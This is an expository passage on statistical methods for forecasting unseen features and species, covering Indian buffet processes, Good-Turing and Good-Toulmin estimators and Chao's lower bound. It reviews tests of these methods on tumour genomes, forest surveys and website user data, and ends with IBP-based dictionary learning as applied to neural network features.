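An IBP can forecast how many new features will appear in the next M rows, but it can't estimate how many remain in total, because that number is already infinite under its prior. A beta-Bernoulli model gives a finite total, but the estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions about rare features.

The table below shows an invented case in which a researcher has found 4,000 distinct features in 1,000 rows, with an average of 8 per row. Three models reproduce both numbers.

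| Model | Singletons expected | New features in the next 1,000 rows | Features missing in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-Bernoulli, σ = −1 | 2,000 | 1,333 | 4,000 |
| Beta-Bernoulli, σ = −0.1 | 2,230 | 1,655 | 32,500 |
| IBP, σ = 0 | 2,280 | 1,718 | unlimited |

The forecasts for the next 1,000 rows differ by less than a third, while the estimates of the number of undiscovered features range from 4,000 to infinity. The number of singletons can be used to distinguish the model with σ = −1 from the others. But the difference between 2,230 and 2,280 singletons is about one standard deviation, so the count could hardly be used to distinguish a total of 36,500 features from an infinite one. The same difficulty would arise with any other family of models too, because any estimator of the total relies on some assumption about features too rare to have been observed.

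Ghilotti and colleagues leave the choice between a finite and an infinite total to the analyst and suggest two visual checks. In the first, the analyst plots the number of distinct features against the number of rows, averaged over all possible orders of the rows, and compares the curve with what each fitted model predicts. The second does the same for the number of features seen in exactly one row, exactly two rows, and so on. These checks favoured an infinite total for the Danish plants and a finite one for the Panamanian trees. Since a Danish forest does not contain infinitely many plant species, the Danish result means only that the infinite model better described how new species kept appearing over the 102 plots.

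Masoero and colleagues similarly use an infinite model for genetic variants. They acknowledge that the length of the genome limits the number of possible variants, but the limit is far above the number any study could observe. Assuming a fixed total can also make a forecast worse if the total is wrong. Beraha, Masoero and colleagues (2025), in *Online activity prediction via generalized Indian buffet process models*, point out that a fixed total forces the curve of new features to level off at that total, whereas the number of new users in their website data often keeps growing as a power law.

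Researchers can also estimate the prevalence of the most common unseen feature instead of the total, because this prevalence is finite in both families. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for modal missing species and features* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit that the prevalence has at most a chosen probability, such as 5%, of exceeding. The paper applies this method to police records of a Mafia-type organization near Milan, to judge whether an active member could still have escaped notice.

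For an IBP with known parameters, the rate measure gives such a limit directly. The number of unseen features with prevalence above t is Poisson with mean ∫ₜ¹ (1 − θ)^N ν(dθ), and the limit is the value of t at which the probability that there are none is 95%. With α = 50, c = 1 and N = 1,000, the limit is about 1 in 200 if σ is 0 and about 1 in 150 if σ is 0.5. The two limits are close, but the forecasts of new features in the next 1,000 rows are 35 and 1,478. A researcher can therefore rule out common missing features much more confidently than they can estimate the number of rare ones.

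### When features have locations

In every model so far, a feature's label is only a name, drawn independently of the other labels, so knowing what the discovered features are like doesn't help to predict the rest. These models discard information when features are directions in activation space.

*Extended feature allocation models* (Beraha, Camerlenghi and Ghilotti, 2025) lets the labels depend on one another. It proves that a forecast of new features depends on N alone only if the features and their prevalences form a Poisson process. It also proves that the forecast depends on N and K alone only if they form a Poisson process with a random overall rate, such as the gamma mixture of IBPs, or consist of a random finite number of independent features, such as a mixture of beta-Bernoulli models. None of these models can use labels, so the forecast of a model that does must depend on more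 than N and K.

Beraha and colleagues then build two models. One assumes that labels form clusters. They applied it to 469 genetic variants from 221 patients with glioblastoma, a brain cancer. A language model had turned a written description of each variant into 384 numbers, which they reduced to 5. After fitting the model to the first 73 patients, they forecast the number of new variants about as well as models without labels. They also forecast how many clusters the full set of patients would show, and the forecast agreed with the result of fitting the model to everyone. Under their choice of prior, the number of new clusters grows only logarithmically even when the number of new variants follows a power law. If a network's features behaved this way, new kinds of feature would become scarce long before new features did.

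The other model assumes that labels repel each other, as mature trees do when they compete for space. Beraha and colleagues took the positions of 134 spruces in a German forest and simulated surveys that each recorded only some of them. From 10, 20 and 30 surveys, the model estimated totals of 115, 111 and 114 trees. These estimates are too low, partly because of an approximation that speeds up the calculation. The model also mapped where the missing trees were likely to be, and the map matched their true positions well.

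Both kinds of dependence are plausible for a network's features. Directions that overlap interfere, so training should push some of them apart, while features with related meanings might point in similar directions. Labels would also help with duplicates. *Bayesian Nonparametric Factor Analysis via Marginalized Dirichlet Process Column Clustering* (2026) notes that the beta process has no mechanism for identifying two dictionary elements as redundant, even when they point in nearly the same direction. If an autoencoder learns one feature twice, an IBP fitted to its latents counts it twice. The paper's model groups similar columns and uses the number of groups as the number of factors.

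It is less clear that repulsion would help locate missing features. In a forest, the gaps between known trees show where others could stand, but activation space has room for so many nearly perpendicular directions that the known ones probably rule out very few others. Beraha and colleagues leave repulsive models in high dimensions to future work.

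## What can be predicted without a prior

The IBP and the beta-Bernoulli model both assume a particular distribution for the prevalences of rare features. Other estimators use only N and the frequency counts Q₁ (the number of singletons), Q₂ (the number of features seen in exactly two rows), and so on. They still require the new rows to come from the same source as the old ones.

A small bird survey can illustrate them. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, give records from 17 half-hour surveys in an Australian national park. The surveys are the rows and the species are the features. Observers recorded 38 species:

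| Surveys in which a species appeared | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of species | 12 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

### The next row

The Good-Turing estimator predicts Q₁/N new features in the next row. For the birds, that is 12/17, or about 0.7 new species in the next survey.

To see why, imagine that row N + 1 has already arrived. A feature is new in that row if it appears there and nowhere else, which makes it a singleton among the N + 1 rows. Because the order of the rows doesn't matter, each singleton is equally likely to be in any of them, so the last row contains 1/(N + 1) of the singletons on average. The estimator uses the number of singletons in N rows in place of the unknown number in N + 1.

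Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised the original method, for species, while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Ayed and colleagues proved a guarantee for the version with features. If features occur independently and a row contains W of them on average, the mean squared error is at most

W²/N² + W(2N + 1)/(N(N + 1)),

which is about 2W/N when N is large. No other estimator can guarantee an error that shrinks at a faster rate. With W = 50 and N = 1,000, the typical error (the square root of this bound) is at most 0.32 features. That is small compared with the 1.78 new features that an IBP with α = 50, c = 1 and σ = 0.5 predicts for the next row, but large compared with the 0.05 it predicts when σ is 0.

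Ayed and colleagues showed that the IBP also forecasts Q₁/N new features, whatever the values of c and σ, if a researcher estimates α from the number of singletons. The choice of prior therefore makes no difference to a forecast for one more row.

The estimate is unstable when there are few singletons. In an example from *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026), a language model answers the same question 15 times. Three meanings occur only once, so the estimated probability of a new meaning in the next answer is 3/15 = 0.2. One singleton more or fewer would change it to 0.27 or 0.13. The paper's correction moves the estimate towards 0.5 when singletons make up much of the sample. This correction doesn't carry over directly to features, because a row can contain many new features, so their expected number can exceed 1.

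### Doubling the sample

For M further rows, let r = M/N. The Good-Toulmin estimator is the series

rQ₁ − r²Q₂ + r³Q₃ − r⁴Q₄ + …

It follows from the Poisson distribution. Suppose a rare feature appears λ times on average in N rows. The probability that it is absent from those rows but present in the next M is e^(−λ)(1 − e^(−rλ)), which expands to

e^(−λ) × (rλ − r²λ²/2! + r³λ³/3! − …).

The probability that the feature appears in exactly m of the first N rows is e^(−λ)λ^m/m!, so each term of the expansion is one of these probabilities times a power of r. Summing over all features turns the probabilities into expected frequency counts, which the estimator replaces with the observed counts. The forecast is right on average whatever the prevalences are, apart from the small error in the Poisson approximation.

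The method goes back to the 1940s, when the naturalist Alexander Corbet, who had trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years, asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Corbet had caught 118 species once, 74 twice and 44 three times, and the series 118 − 74 + 44 − … gives an estimate of 75 new species (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2016, *Estimating the number of unseen species*).

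For the birds, 17 more surveys should bring 12 − 8 + 3 − 3 + … = 10 new species. Each species that appears in either set of surveys changes the forecast's error by one, up or down, so if species occur independently, the variance of the error is about 38 + 10 = 48 and the typical error is about 7 species.

The series also agrees with the IBP formula when the data follow an IBP. With α = 50, c = 1 and σ = 0, the expected number of features seen in exactly m rows is 50/m. The series then gives 50 × (1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − …) ≈ 34.7 new features in the next 1,000 rows, and the IBP formula gives 34.6.

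### Beyond twice the data

When M is greater than N, r is greater than 1, so its powers grow without limit. The largest weights then go to the most common features, which are the least informative about the missing ones.

For the next 34 bird surveys, r is 2 and the series predicts 135,712 new species. One species that appeared in all 17 surveys accounts for 2¹⁷ = 131,072 of them. If observers had missed it in one survey, it would have contributed −2¹⁶ = −65,536 instead, and the forecast would have been about −60,900. The average of the forecasts over many repetitions can still be right, but any single forecast is useless.

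Cutting the series off after a fixed number of terms reduces the variance but adds a bias, which tends to switch sign as the cut-off moves. Orlitsky and colleagues therefore average over random cut-offs, so that the biases largely cancel. This multiplies each term by the probability that the cut-off comes no earlier than that term. With their recommended settings, the weights for the bird data are 0.75 for the first term, 0.25 for the second and zero for the rest. The forecast for the next 34 surveys is 2 × 0.75 × 12 − 4 × 0.25 × 8 = 10 new species. The original series predicted as many from only 17 more surveys, so some bias probably remains.

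Without further assumptions, forecasts can reach only about ln N times the sample, even with smoothing. Orlitsky and colleagues measure the error as a fraction of the largest number of new species that could appear. They proved that smoothed estimators keep the mean square of this fraction below a constant times N^(−1/r), whatever the prevalences, and that no estimator can do better in the worst case than N^(−b/r), up to a constant factor, for some fixed number b. At r = ln N, N^(−1/r) equals 1/e however large N is, so more data no longer helps. The value of ln N is about 7 for 1,000 rows and 14 for a million, so a thousand times as much data only doubles the multiple. These are not exact cut-offs, because the theorems leave the constants open.

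The limit applies to the least favourable prevalences, and prediction can be easier on real data. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* (Schmitz and Rahmann, 2025) compared methods on real and simulated counts of individuals. The best extrapolation methods were accurate for samples up to ten times the original size. The review does not cover incidence matrices.

### A lower bound on the total

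Chao's estimator uses the Good-Turing idea twice. First, Q₁/N estimates the combined prevalence of all the missing features. Second, similar reasoning estimates the average prevalence of the singletons as 2Q₂/((N − 1)Q₁). Missing features should on average be no more common than singletons. Dividing the first number by the second therefore gives a lower bound on the number of missing features:

(N − 1)/N × Q₁²/(2Q₂).

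For the birds, this lower bound is (16/17) × 144/16 ≈ 8.5 missing species, for a total of about 46.5. Chao and Colwell give a 95% interval of 40.3 to 69.8 for the total. The bound is close to the truth only if the missing species are about as common as the singletons. The Good-Toulmin forecast of 10 new species in the next 17 surveys can exceed 8.5 because 8.5 is a lower bound and both numbers are uncertain.

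Chao and Colwell also turn the bound into a forecast by treating all the missing species as equally common. This gives 6.3 new species in the next 17 surveys and 7.9 in the next 34. They advise caution when forecasting beyond twice the original sample.

The bound can be far below the true value. The table shows the bound for the three models matched earlier to 4,000 features in 1,000 rows, calculated from the expected values of Q₁ and Q₂.

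| Model | Features missing in all | Chao's lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-Bernoulli, σ = −1 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Beta-Bernoulli, σ = −0.1 | 32,500 | 2,950 |
| IBP, σ = 0 | unlimited | 3,180 |

### Why no method can find the total

Suppose a network has a million additional features, each with a prevalence of one in a trillion. The chance that any of them appears in 1,000 rows is about one in 1,000. The table of observations would almost certainly be the same with or without them, so no calculation based on the table can show whether the total is a million higher. The unseen-feature count avoids this problem because features that rare will almost certainly be absent from the next 1,000 rows too.

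*Estimating the Number of Classes* (Mao and Lindsay, 2007) works out the consequences for confidence intervals on the odds that a class goes undetected, when each sampled individual belongs to one class. If a method always gives a finite interval, then for some populations the interval almost never contains the true odds. A valid 95% upper limit must be infinite at least 95% of the time. *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes* (Mao, 2008) reports that the total number of individuals is also unidentifiable when they have different, unknown probabilities of capture. The capture data have the same form as a feature incidence matrix, with individuals in place of features and capture sessions in place of rows.

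Lower bounds remain possible, and researchers can raise them by using more of the frequency counts. In one of Mao and Lindsay's examples, 2,586 gene fragments came from 1,825 different genes. The estimated lower bound on the total number of genes was about 5,900 using only the genes seen once or twice, about 7,000 using those seen up to four times, and about 8,000 using those seen up to ten times. Each step reduces the bias but makes the estimate more variable. A more cautious 95% lower limit was about 4,400 genes.

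Orlitsky and colleagues note that researchers can estimate the total number of species if they know the minimum prevalence of any species. A similar minimum would let researchers estimate the total number of features in a language model, but nobody has established one.

### When features occur together

The guarantees for features so far assume that features in the same row are independent. Eriksson (2026) removes this assumption in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*. The rows are still independent of one another, but the features in a row can depend on each other in any way. In a record of phone calls, for example, separate calls may be independent even though the two people on a call are not. To simplify the proofs, Eriksson treats the numbers of old and new rows as Poisson variables with means N and M, respectively.

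Forecasting is impossible if a row can contain arbitrarily many features. If all the animals in a region lived in one cave, an expedition would find either all of them or none. If every expedition so far had found none, the data would contain no information about whether the cave held ten species or ten million. Eriksson therefore assumes bounded arity, meaning that no row contains more than B features. A TopK dictionary meets this condition when each row is a single token, because at most k latents are active on each token.

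The mean squared error of the Good-Toulmin forecast is the sum of two parts. The first depends only on how common each feature is. It is the expected number of new features plus the expected sum of r^(2m) over the features already seen, where m is the number of rows in which a feature has appeared. The second measures dependence, and each ordered pair of features adds

e^(−(1+r)Nu) × (e^(r(r+1)Nv) − 1).

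Here u is the probability that a row contains at least one of the two features, and v is the probability that it contains both. A pair adds nothing if its features never occur in the same row. For a given u, a pair adds the most when its features always occur together.

If M is at most N, Eriksson proves that the mean squared error is no more than

(Br(r + 1) − r) × E[K] + E[U],

where E[K] is the expected number of features in the first N rows and E[U] is the expected unseen-feature count. This is in turn at most B²r(r + 1)N. For any estimator at all, there are cases in which the error is at least B²rN, so Good-Toulmin is within a factor of 1 + r, or at most 2, of the best possible worst case.

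The factor B² is unavoidable. In a problem with one feature per row, replacing each feature with B copies that always appear together multiplies both the number of new features and the Good-Toulmin forecast by B, so it multiplies the squared error by B².

Suppose that 1,000 rows are expected to show 3,470 features, that the next 1,000 should add 1,478, and that no row has more than 100 features. Eriksson's bound allows a typical error of about 830 features. If the features were independent and the number of rows fixed, the typical error would be about 70. If the expected numbers were instead 374 features found and 35 new ones, the bound would allow an error of about 270, several times the forecast. The actual errors may be much smaller, but the bound alone can't rule out errors this large.

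A researcher would therefore like to estimate the dependence from the data and include it in a forecast interval. Eriksson gives a formula that is right on average, but simulations suggest that its estimates vary too much to be useful. Eriksson also gives a rule of thumb that dependence is negligible if the number of pairs of features that first appear in the same row is small compared with the number of features found. The rule works poorly when rows contain many features. In an IBP with α = 50, c = 1 and σ = 0.5, 1,000 rows would produce about 11,300 such pairs, more than three times the number of features, even though the features are independent by construction.

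Valid intervals under strong dependence remain an open problem. When each row contains at most one feature and M is at most N, Eriksson proves that the error, divided by an estimated standard deviation, approaches a normal distribution as the data grow. For larger M, the paper introduces an estimator whose weights minimize a bound on the worst-case error. In tests with about 1,000 observations and twice as many still to come, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true number between 94.5% and 95.5% of the time. With five times as many to come, coverage stayed near 95% for seven of the eight distributions but fell to 78% for 5,000 equally common species.

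### Assuming only a power law

Forecasts can reach much further if the number of features with prevalence above x is close to a constant times x^(−σ) for small x, with σ between 0 and 1. An IBP with σ above 0 has this property, but so do many other models. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2017), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, show for species data that Q₁/K, the share of singletons, approaches σ as the sample grows. The forecast is then

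K × [(1 + r)^(Q₁/K) − 1].

Eriksson extends the guarantee to rows of dependent features with bounded arity. If the power law is accurate enough, r can grow almost as fast as e^(N^(σ/2)), far faster than log N.

The formula's accuracy depends on whether the power law holds. It holds for an IBP with α = 50, c = 1 and σ = 0.5. Applied to the expected counts after 1,000 rows, the formula predicts about 117,400 new features in the next 999,000 rows, fairly close to the true expectation of 109,300. An IBP with σ = 0 and c = 16.8 is expected to produce just as many features in the first 1,000 rows, but it doesn't follow a power law. In that case the formula predicts about 14,500 new features, while the true expectation is about 5,800.

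For the birds, the share of singletons is 12/38 ≈ 0.32, and the formula predicts 9 new species in the next 17 surveys and 16 in the next 34. For the next 34 surveys, the smoothed series predicted 10 new species and the forecast based on Chao's bound predicted 8.

Eriksson compared the methods on the text of *Hamlet*, butterfly records, genome fragments, simulated packs of trading cards and messages from a social network. Neither the power-law formula nor the estimator with optimized weights was consistently better, even when predicting far ahead. For the social network messages, the results changed completely after shuffling, a strong sign that the messages were not exchangeable. Methods that did well on the shuffled messages did not necessarily do well on the messages in their original order. Eriksson suggests testing for this by using the first part of the data to forecast the rest.

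## How the forecasts did in genetics, ecology and online experiments

A statistician can test a forecasting method on existing data by fitting it to some of the rows, forecasting how many new features the other rows contain, and then counting them. The table lists the main tests of this kind.

| Data | Row | Column | Rows used, N | Rows hidden, M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour genomes, 33 cancer types | patient | mutation | 5% of each type, about 16 on average | the other 95%, about 296 |
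| Tumour genomes, ten largest types | patient | mutation | 10 | all other patients of that type |
| Two cancer databases, 412 genes | patient | mutation | about 8,200 | 9,091 |
| Genomes simulated from population records | person | variant | 3% of each population | the other 97% |
| Online shops and website experiments | day | user | mostly 7 | mostly 21 |

### Forecasting from a twentieth of the patients

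The Cancer Genome Atlas lists mutations in the tumours of 10,295 patients. Masoero and colleagues treated each of its 33 cancer types as a separate dataset, divided it into 20 equal parts, and used each part in turn to forecast the number of new mutations in the other 19. This gave 660 forecasts per method. They measured each error as a percentage of the true number.

They compared the IBP with four other methods:

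- a beta-Bernoulli model, which has a finite total
- the smoothed Good-Toulmin estimator
- a linear program, which searches for a set of prevalences whose expected frequency counts match the observed ones
- the jackknife, which extrapolates from how the number of features changes when the analyst leaves out a few rows

The IBP, the jackknife and the linear program had similar errors, and all three did better than the other two methods. The simplest version of the jackknife gives almost the same forecast as the original buffet process with α set to the number of singletons. The version tested adds terms that let the curve grow faster.

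By default, the linear program treats any variant found in more than 1% of the rows as common. In a pilot of 16 patients, even a variant found in only one patient exceeds that threshold, so Masoero and colleagues raised it to 20%.

Their simulations suggest why the beta-Bernoulli model did badly. It beat the IBP on data generated from a beta-Bernoulli model but failed on data with strong power laws, where the IBP still did reasonably well.

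In a further test, Masoero and colleagues used a separate database, MSK-IMPACT, as the follow-up. For each of 412 genes, they took a random 80% of the Atlas patients and forecast the number of new mutations among 9,091 MSK-IMPACT patients. The IBP, the jackknife and the smoothed Good-Toulmin estimator did about equally well, while the linear program was unreliable for genes with few mutations. Good-Toulmin may have done better than in the first test because the horizon was shorter. The follow-up sample (M) was only about 1.1 times the size of the initial sample (N), compared with 19 times in the first test.

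The two databases matched well enough gene by gene, but not by cancer type. For the same cancer type and genes, new mutations could accumulate at substantially different rates in the two databases, so Masoero and colleagues did not try to forecast one from the other by cancer type. Splitting a single database can't reveal this problem, because the old and new rows come from the same source.

They also used gnomAD, a collection of 125,748 exomes (the protein-coding parts of genomes). Privacy rules prevent access to many individual sequences, so they simulated people by drawing each variant independently at its recorded frequency. The IBP and the jackknife again gave similar forecasts from a thirty-third of each population, and both did better than the other methods.

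### Why dependence between genes did little harm

The IBP treats features as independent, although people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together. The accurate forecasts on genetic data support this simplification less than they seem to. The Atlas records somatic mutations, which arise during a patient's life instead of being inherited. The variants in gnomAD are linked by inheritance, but the simulation removed those links by drawing each variant independently.

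Tumour mutations depend on one another in a different way, because some tumours mutate much faster than others. A patient with one rare mutation is therefore likely to have many. An IBP allows little variation in the number of mutations per patient, because that number follows a Poisson distribution.

The forecasts could still be accurate because the expected number of new features doesn't depend on whether features occur independently. It is the sum of each feature's probability of being absent from the old rows and present in the new ones. Dependence mainly makes the actual count vary more around that sum.

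Small forecast errors are weak evidence that the forecast's intervals are right. Suppose a forecast is for 10,000 new variants. The standard deviation of the count is 100 if the variants are independent, but about 224 if they come in groups of five that always appear together. In the grouped case, the typical error is about 2% of the forecast, yet a nominal 95% interval calculated under independence would contain the true number only about 62% of the time.

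### Forecasting from ten patients

*Scaled process priors for Bayesian nonparametric estimation of the unseen genetic variation* tested whether forecasts could work for rare cancers, where researchers may have only a few patients. Checking a forecast requires many patients who weren't used to make it, so the paper used the ten cancer types with the most patients in the Atlas as stand-ins for rare ones. For each type, it picked ten patients at random, forecast how many new mutations would appear in all the others, and repeated this 1,000 times. The accuracy score was 1 minus the relative error, with a minimum of 0, so a forecast of 800 or 1,200 would score 0.8 if the true number was 1,000.

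The scaled process scored higher than the IBP, the jackknife, the linear program and Good-Toulmin for all ten types.

The paper then checked the intervals, using between 5% and 30% of the patients in each type. For each nominal level, it counted how often the interval contained the true number. The scaled process's coverage was closer to the nominal levels than the IBP's, but the paper describes it as "still not perfect".

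One likely reason is that the interval treats σ as known. Suppose ten patients have 1,000 distinct mutations. With σ = 0.5 and a vague prior, the scaled process forecasts about 7,270 new mutations in the next 490 patients, with a 95% interval of roughly 6,790 to 7,750. With σ = 0.54, it forecasts about 8,420, well outside that interval. Of the 1,000 mutations, about 607 would be expected to appear in only one patient under the first value and about 634 under the second. These counts differ by less than two standard deviations, so the data could not clearly distinguish the two values of σ.

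### When the detector changes

All these forecasts assume that the follow-up study detects variants as well as the pilot did. Masoero and colleagues also modelled follow-up studies that do not.

A sequencing machine reads each position in a genome several times, and the average number of reads is the depth, λ. Some reads fail, and the software records a variant only if at least T usable reads differ from a reference genome. In the model, the number of reads is Poisson with mean λ, and each read fails with probability p. The number of usable reads is then Poisson with mean λ(1 − p), and the detection probability φ is the chance that this number is at least T.

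With T = 45 and p = 0.01, φ is almost 1 at a depth of 100 but about 0.76 at a depth of 50, so halving the depth loses about a quarter of the appearances.

The pilot and the follow-up each get their own φ in the forecast:

∫ (1 − φ_pilot θ)^N × [1 − (1 − φ_follow θ)^M] ν(dθ).

The table applies this to the running example with α = 50, c = 1 and N = M = 1,000.

| Depth of pilot | Depth of follow-up | New features, σ = 0 | New features, σ = 0.5 |
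|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 35 | 1,478 |
| 100 | 50 | 28 | 1,160 |
| 50 | 100 | 42 | 1,620 |

The last row has the most new features because the deeper follow-up also picks up features that the pilot missed.

Masoero and colleagues tested the formula on Atlas data with the sequencing depth falling from 100 to 50. The IBP forecast the follow-up better than the jackknife and the linear program, neither of which could account for the change in depth. This was an easy test for the IBP, because they had redrawn every mutation independently at its recorded frequency. In a harder test, they kept the real MSK-IMPACT patients and deleted about 15% of the recorded mutations at random, and the IBP again did best.

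The model can also help plan a study. Masoero and colleagues assumed that sequencing M patients at depth λ costs M × log λ, and set a budget that would cover half the MSK-IMPACT patients at the full depth of 480. They found that a depth of 62 was better. The same budget then covers about 6,800 patients instead of 4,500, and the number of new variants per gene rises by about 11% on average.

### Forests, and telling a finite total from an infinite one

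Ghilotti and colleagues held out no plots when they analysed the Danish plants and the Panamanian trees, so their results are forecasts that a later survey could test. For 100 more plots, they expect about 50 new plant species in the Danish forest (95% interval 37 to 64 under the narrower prior) and about 19 new tree species in Panama (11 to 29).

The choice between a finite and an infinite model was made by comparing expected and observed discovery curves and frequency counts. The infinite model was chosen for the Danish plants, with a fitted σ of 0.17, and the finite model for the Panamanian trees, with a fitted σ of −0.29.

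Simulations show how far this check can be trusted. In one, Ghilotti and colleagues created 600 features, a third with a prevalence of 0.5%, a third with 1% and a third with 1.5%. With N = 250, the check correctly favoured the finite model. The finite models also forecast well from only 50 rows, when about 230 of the features should have appeared. When they deliberately centred the prior on a total of 400 instead of 600, a negative binomial prior with a large variance still recovered the true total from 50 rows, while the Poisson prior did worse. But every feature had a prevalence of at least 0.5%, so even the rarest would soon appear.

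Another simulation had a million features, the kth with prevalence 1/k. With N = 50, the check wrongly favoured the infinite model. Only about 516 of the features were expected to have appeared by then, so the data contained no sign of an upper limit. The check can show whether discovery has begun to level off, but not whether the total is finite.

The gamma mixture of IBPs, an infinite model, still forecast the growth in new features well, whereas Good-Toulmin was accurate only over short horizons. When the prior variance of α was 0.01, which makes the mixture almost an ordinary IBP, the true curve sometimes fell outside the 95% band. A variance of 100 gave wider and more reliable bands.

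Uncertainty about the other parameters can matter even more. When Ghilotti and colleagues put priors on c and σ as well, and a wide prior on the total, their estimate for the Panamanian trees rose from 296 species to 320, and the interval widened from 278–316 to 262–447.

### Forecasting the users of a website

Companies run A/B tests, in which they show different versions of a website to different users, and they need to know how long a test must run to reach enough people. In *A Nonparametric Bayes Approach to Online Activity Prediction*, Beraha, Masoero and colleagues (2024) treated each day as a row and each user as a column, so a new user is a new feature. They tried the scaled process on 210 experiments from an online retailer. The process ranked first more than twice as often as an earlier Bayesian method that fixes the number of potential users in advance, though the rankings don't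 show how large the errors were.

Beraha and colleagues extended the tests in 2025 to three public datasets and 759 A/B tests run by a company. Most forecasts used the first 7 days to predict the next 21. The pilots had from 34 to hundreds of millions of users. The new models did at least as well as the best existing methods and often better, especially when the pilot lasted only a few days.

These tests kept the days in order, so they were closer to real forecasting than a random split of patients. Exchangeability is also harder to assume for days, since a sale or a holiday can make one day unlike the next. Beraha and colleagues warn that assuming a constant rate of activity for each user can bias a forecast. They found that a model that uses only the day each user first appears can work better than one that uses all of each user's daily activity.

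The number of new users per day falls even when a site stays busy, because each user is counted only on their first appearance. In records from one group of online shops, about 190,000 new users appeared on the first day of a 28-day window, but only about 60,000 on the last. By then most regular visitors had already appeared.

### Columns and rows that researchers can rely on

In the real datasets, each column had an identity that did not depend on the forecasting method. A mutation has a position in a reference genome, a tree belongs to a named species, and a website user has an account number. Researchers could therefore tell whether a mutation, species or user in a new row had appeared before.

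Even a small rate of labelling errors would spoil a forecast. With α = 50, c = 1 and σ = 0, a table of 1,000 rows contains about 50,000 ones. If 1% of these get wrong labels that each occur only once, the table gains about 500 false singletons, compared with about 50 real ones. The Good-Turing forecast for the next row rises from 0.05 new features to about 0.55. A hold-out test would not reveal the mistake, because the held-out rows would contain false labels at the same rate.

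The rows were equally well defined, because researchers could count the patients, forest plots or days and knew how each had entered the data. When Masoero and colleagues found that two cancer databases differed, they could restrict the comparison to individual genes, where the databases were similar. Without a record of where the rows came from, they could have mistaken a change of source for a failure of the model.

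## Learning the dictionary and its size together

Unlike mutations or species, a network's features have no established labels, so researchers must infer the columns of the incidence matrix from the activations. Sparse autoencoders do this with a width the researcher sets in advance. Statisticians have used the IBP to infer the number of columns together with the dictionary and the incidence matrix.

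### A dictionary with no fixed width

The model treats the activations x in each row as a sum of feature directions plus noise:

x = D(s ⊙ w) + ε

The columns of D are the directions. The vector s is the corresponding row of the incidence matrix, and w gives each feature a strength. ⊙ multiplies s and w entry by entry, so a feature contributes only when its entry in s is 1. The noise ε is usually Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. *Spectral Methods for Nonparametric Models* (2017) describes the general task as inferring the dictionary, the prevalences and the zeros and ones together. With an IBP prior on the incidence matrix, D can have any number of columns.

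A sparse autoencoder's decoder has the same linear form, with the latents in place of s ⊙ w. *Priors in Time* (2025) interprets the training loss in Bayesian terms, with the squared error measuring how well the model fits the data and the sparsity penalty acting as a prior on the latents. The IBP model differs mainly in having no fixed width and no encoder. Without an encoder, inferring which features are present requires a separate computation for each row.

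### How a new column gets in

There are far too many possible incidence matrices to compare them all. Researchers therefore use Gibbs sampling, which revisits the entries one by one and redraws each from its probability given everything else. Because the rows are exchangeable, the sampler can treat whichever row it is visiting as the last customer at the buffet. Griffiths and Ghahramani update a row in two steps:

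1. If m other rows have a feature, its prior probability in this row is m/N. The sampler combines this with how well the row's data fit with and without the feature, then draws a 0 or a 1.
2. The sampler considers giving the row 0, 1, 2 or more features that no other row has. The prior for this number is Poisson with mean α/N, and the sampler again weighs it against the fit.

To see what counts as evidence for a new column, subtract the known features from the row and let R be the squared length of what remains. Suppose the row has d numbers, the noise has variance v, every strength is 1, and the entries of a new direction have variance t × v. The log odds of one new feature against none are then

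R/(2v) × t/(1 + t) − (d/2) ln(1 + t) − ln(N/α).

The first term is the improvement in fit, the second is a penalty for adding a direction with d adjustable numbers, and the third comes from the IBP.

One example has d = 36, α = 1, N = 100, a noise standard deviation of 0.5 and directions whose entries have variance 1. Noise alone gives R an average of 9, and a new feature becomes more likely than not once R exceeds 21. Increasing N to 10,000 rows raises this threshold only to 23.9, so the prior has little influence. The assumed noise level has much more influence, as the table shows for data whose true noise has a standard deviation of 0.5.

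| Assumed noise (standard deviation) | R needed for a new feature | Share of pure-noise rows above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.4 | about 77% |
| 0.5 | 21.0 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 68.3 | almost none |

The model would add spurious features to most rows if the assumed noise level were half the true one, and would miss real features if it were twice the true one. Griffiths and Ghahramani avoid choosing a value by sampling the noise level along with the other unknowns. This works if the variation that the features don't explain is Gaussian noise.

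The procedure also makes faint features hard to find. The evidence in a single row must justify adding a new column before other rows can use it, even if the evidence from all the rows together would be overwhelming. Griffiths and Ghahramani warn that making such changes one at a time is slow on large problems and tends to get stuck.

### How many features the experiments recovered

Griffiths and Ghahramani tested their sampler on 100 simulated images of 6 × 6 pixels. They built the images from four features, each present with probability 0.5, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The sampler settled after about 100 of its 1,000 sweeps. The most probable number of features was about six, two more than the true number. Four of these matched the real features and appeared in about 40 images on average, while the others appeared in fewer than five on average.

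Although the extra columns have little effect on how well the images are reconstructed, they greatly affect the forecast of new features. If two of them are singletons, meaning each is active in only one of the 100 images, the Good-Turing estimator predicts 2/100 = 0.02 new features in the next image, even though none remain to be discovered.

*Posterior Contraction Rates of the Phylogenetic Indian Buffet Processes* (2013) reports the same problem in simulations with six true features. The IBP overestimated their number by adding many features that only a few samples had, so the paper counts only features that at least five samples share. This cutoff may correct the count, but it makes a forecast impossible because it sets Q₁ through Q₄ to zero, and Good-Turing would then predict no new features whether or not rare ones remained.

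Li, Zhou and colleagues prove in *Posterior Contraction Rate of Sparse Latent Feature Models with Application to Proteomics* (2019) that, under a mild sparsity condition, the inferred feature matrix converges to the true one as the data grow. But the feature count can be wrong even when the matrix is recovered well. The 2013 simulations measure recovery by how many features each pair of samples shares, and a spurious singleton, which only one sample has, doesn't change that number for any two different samples.

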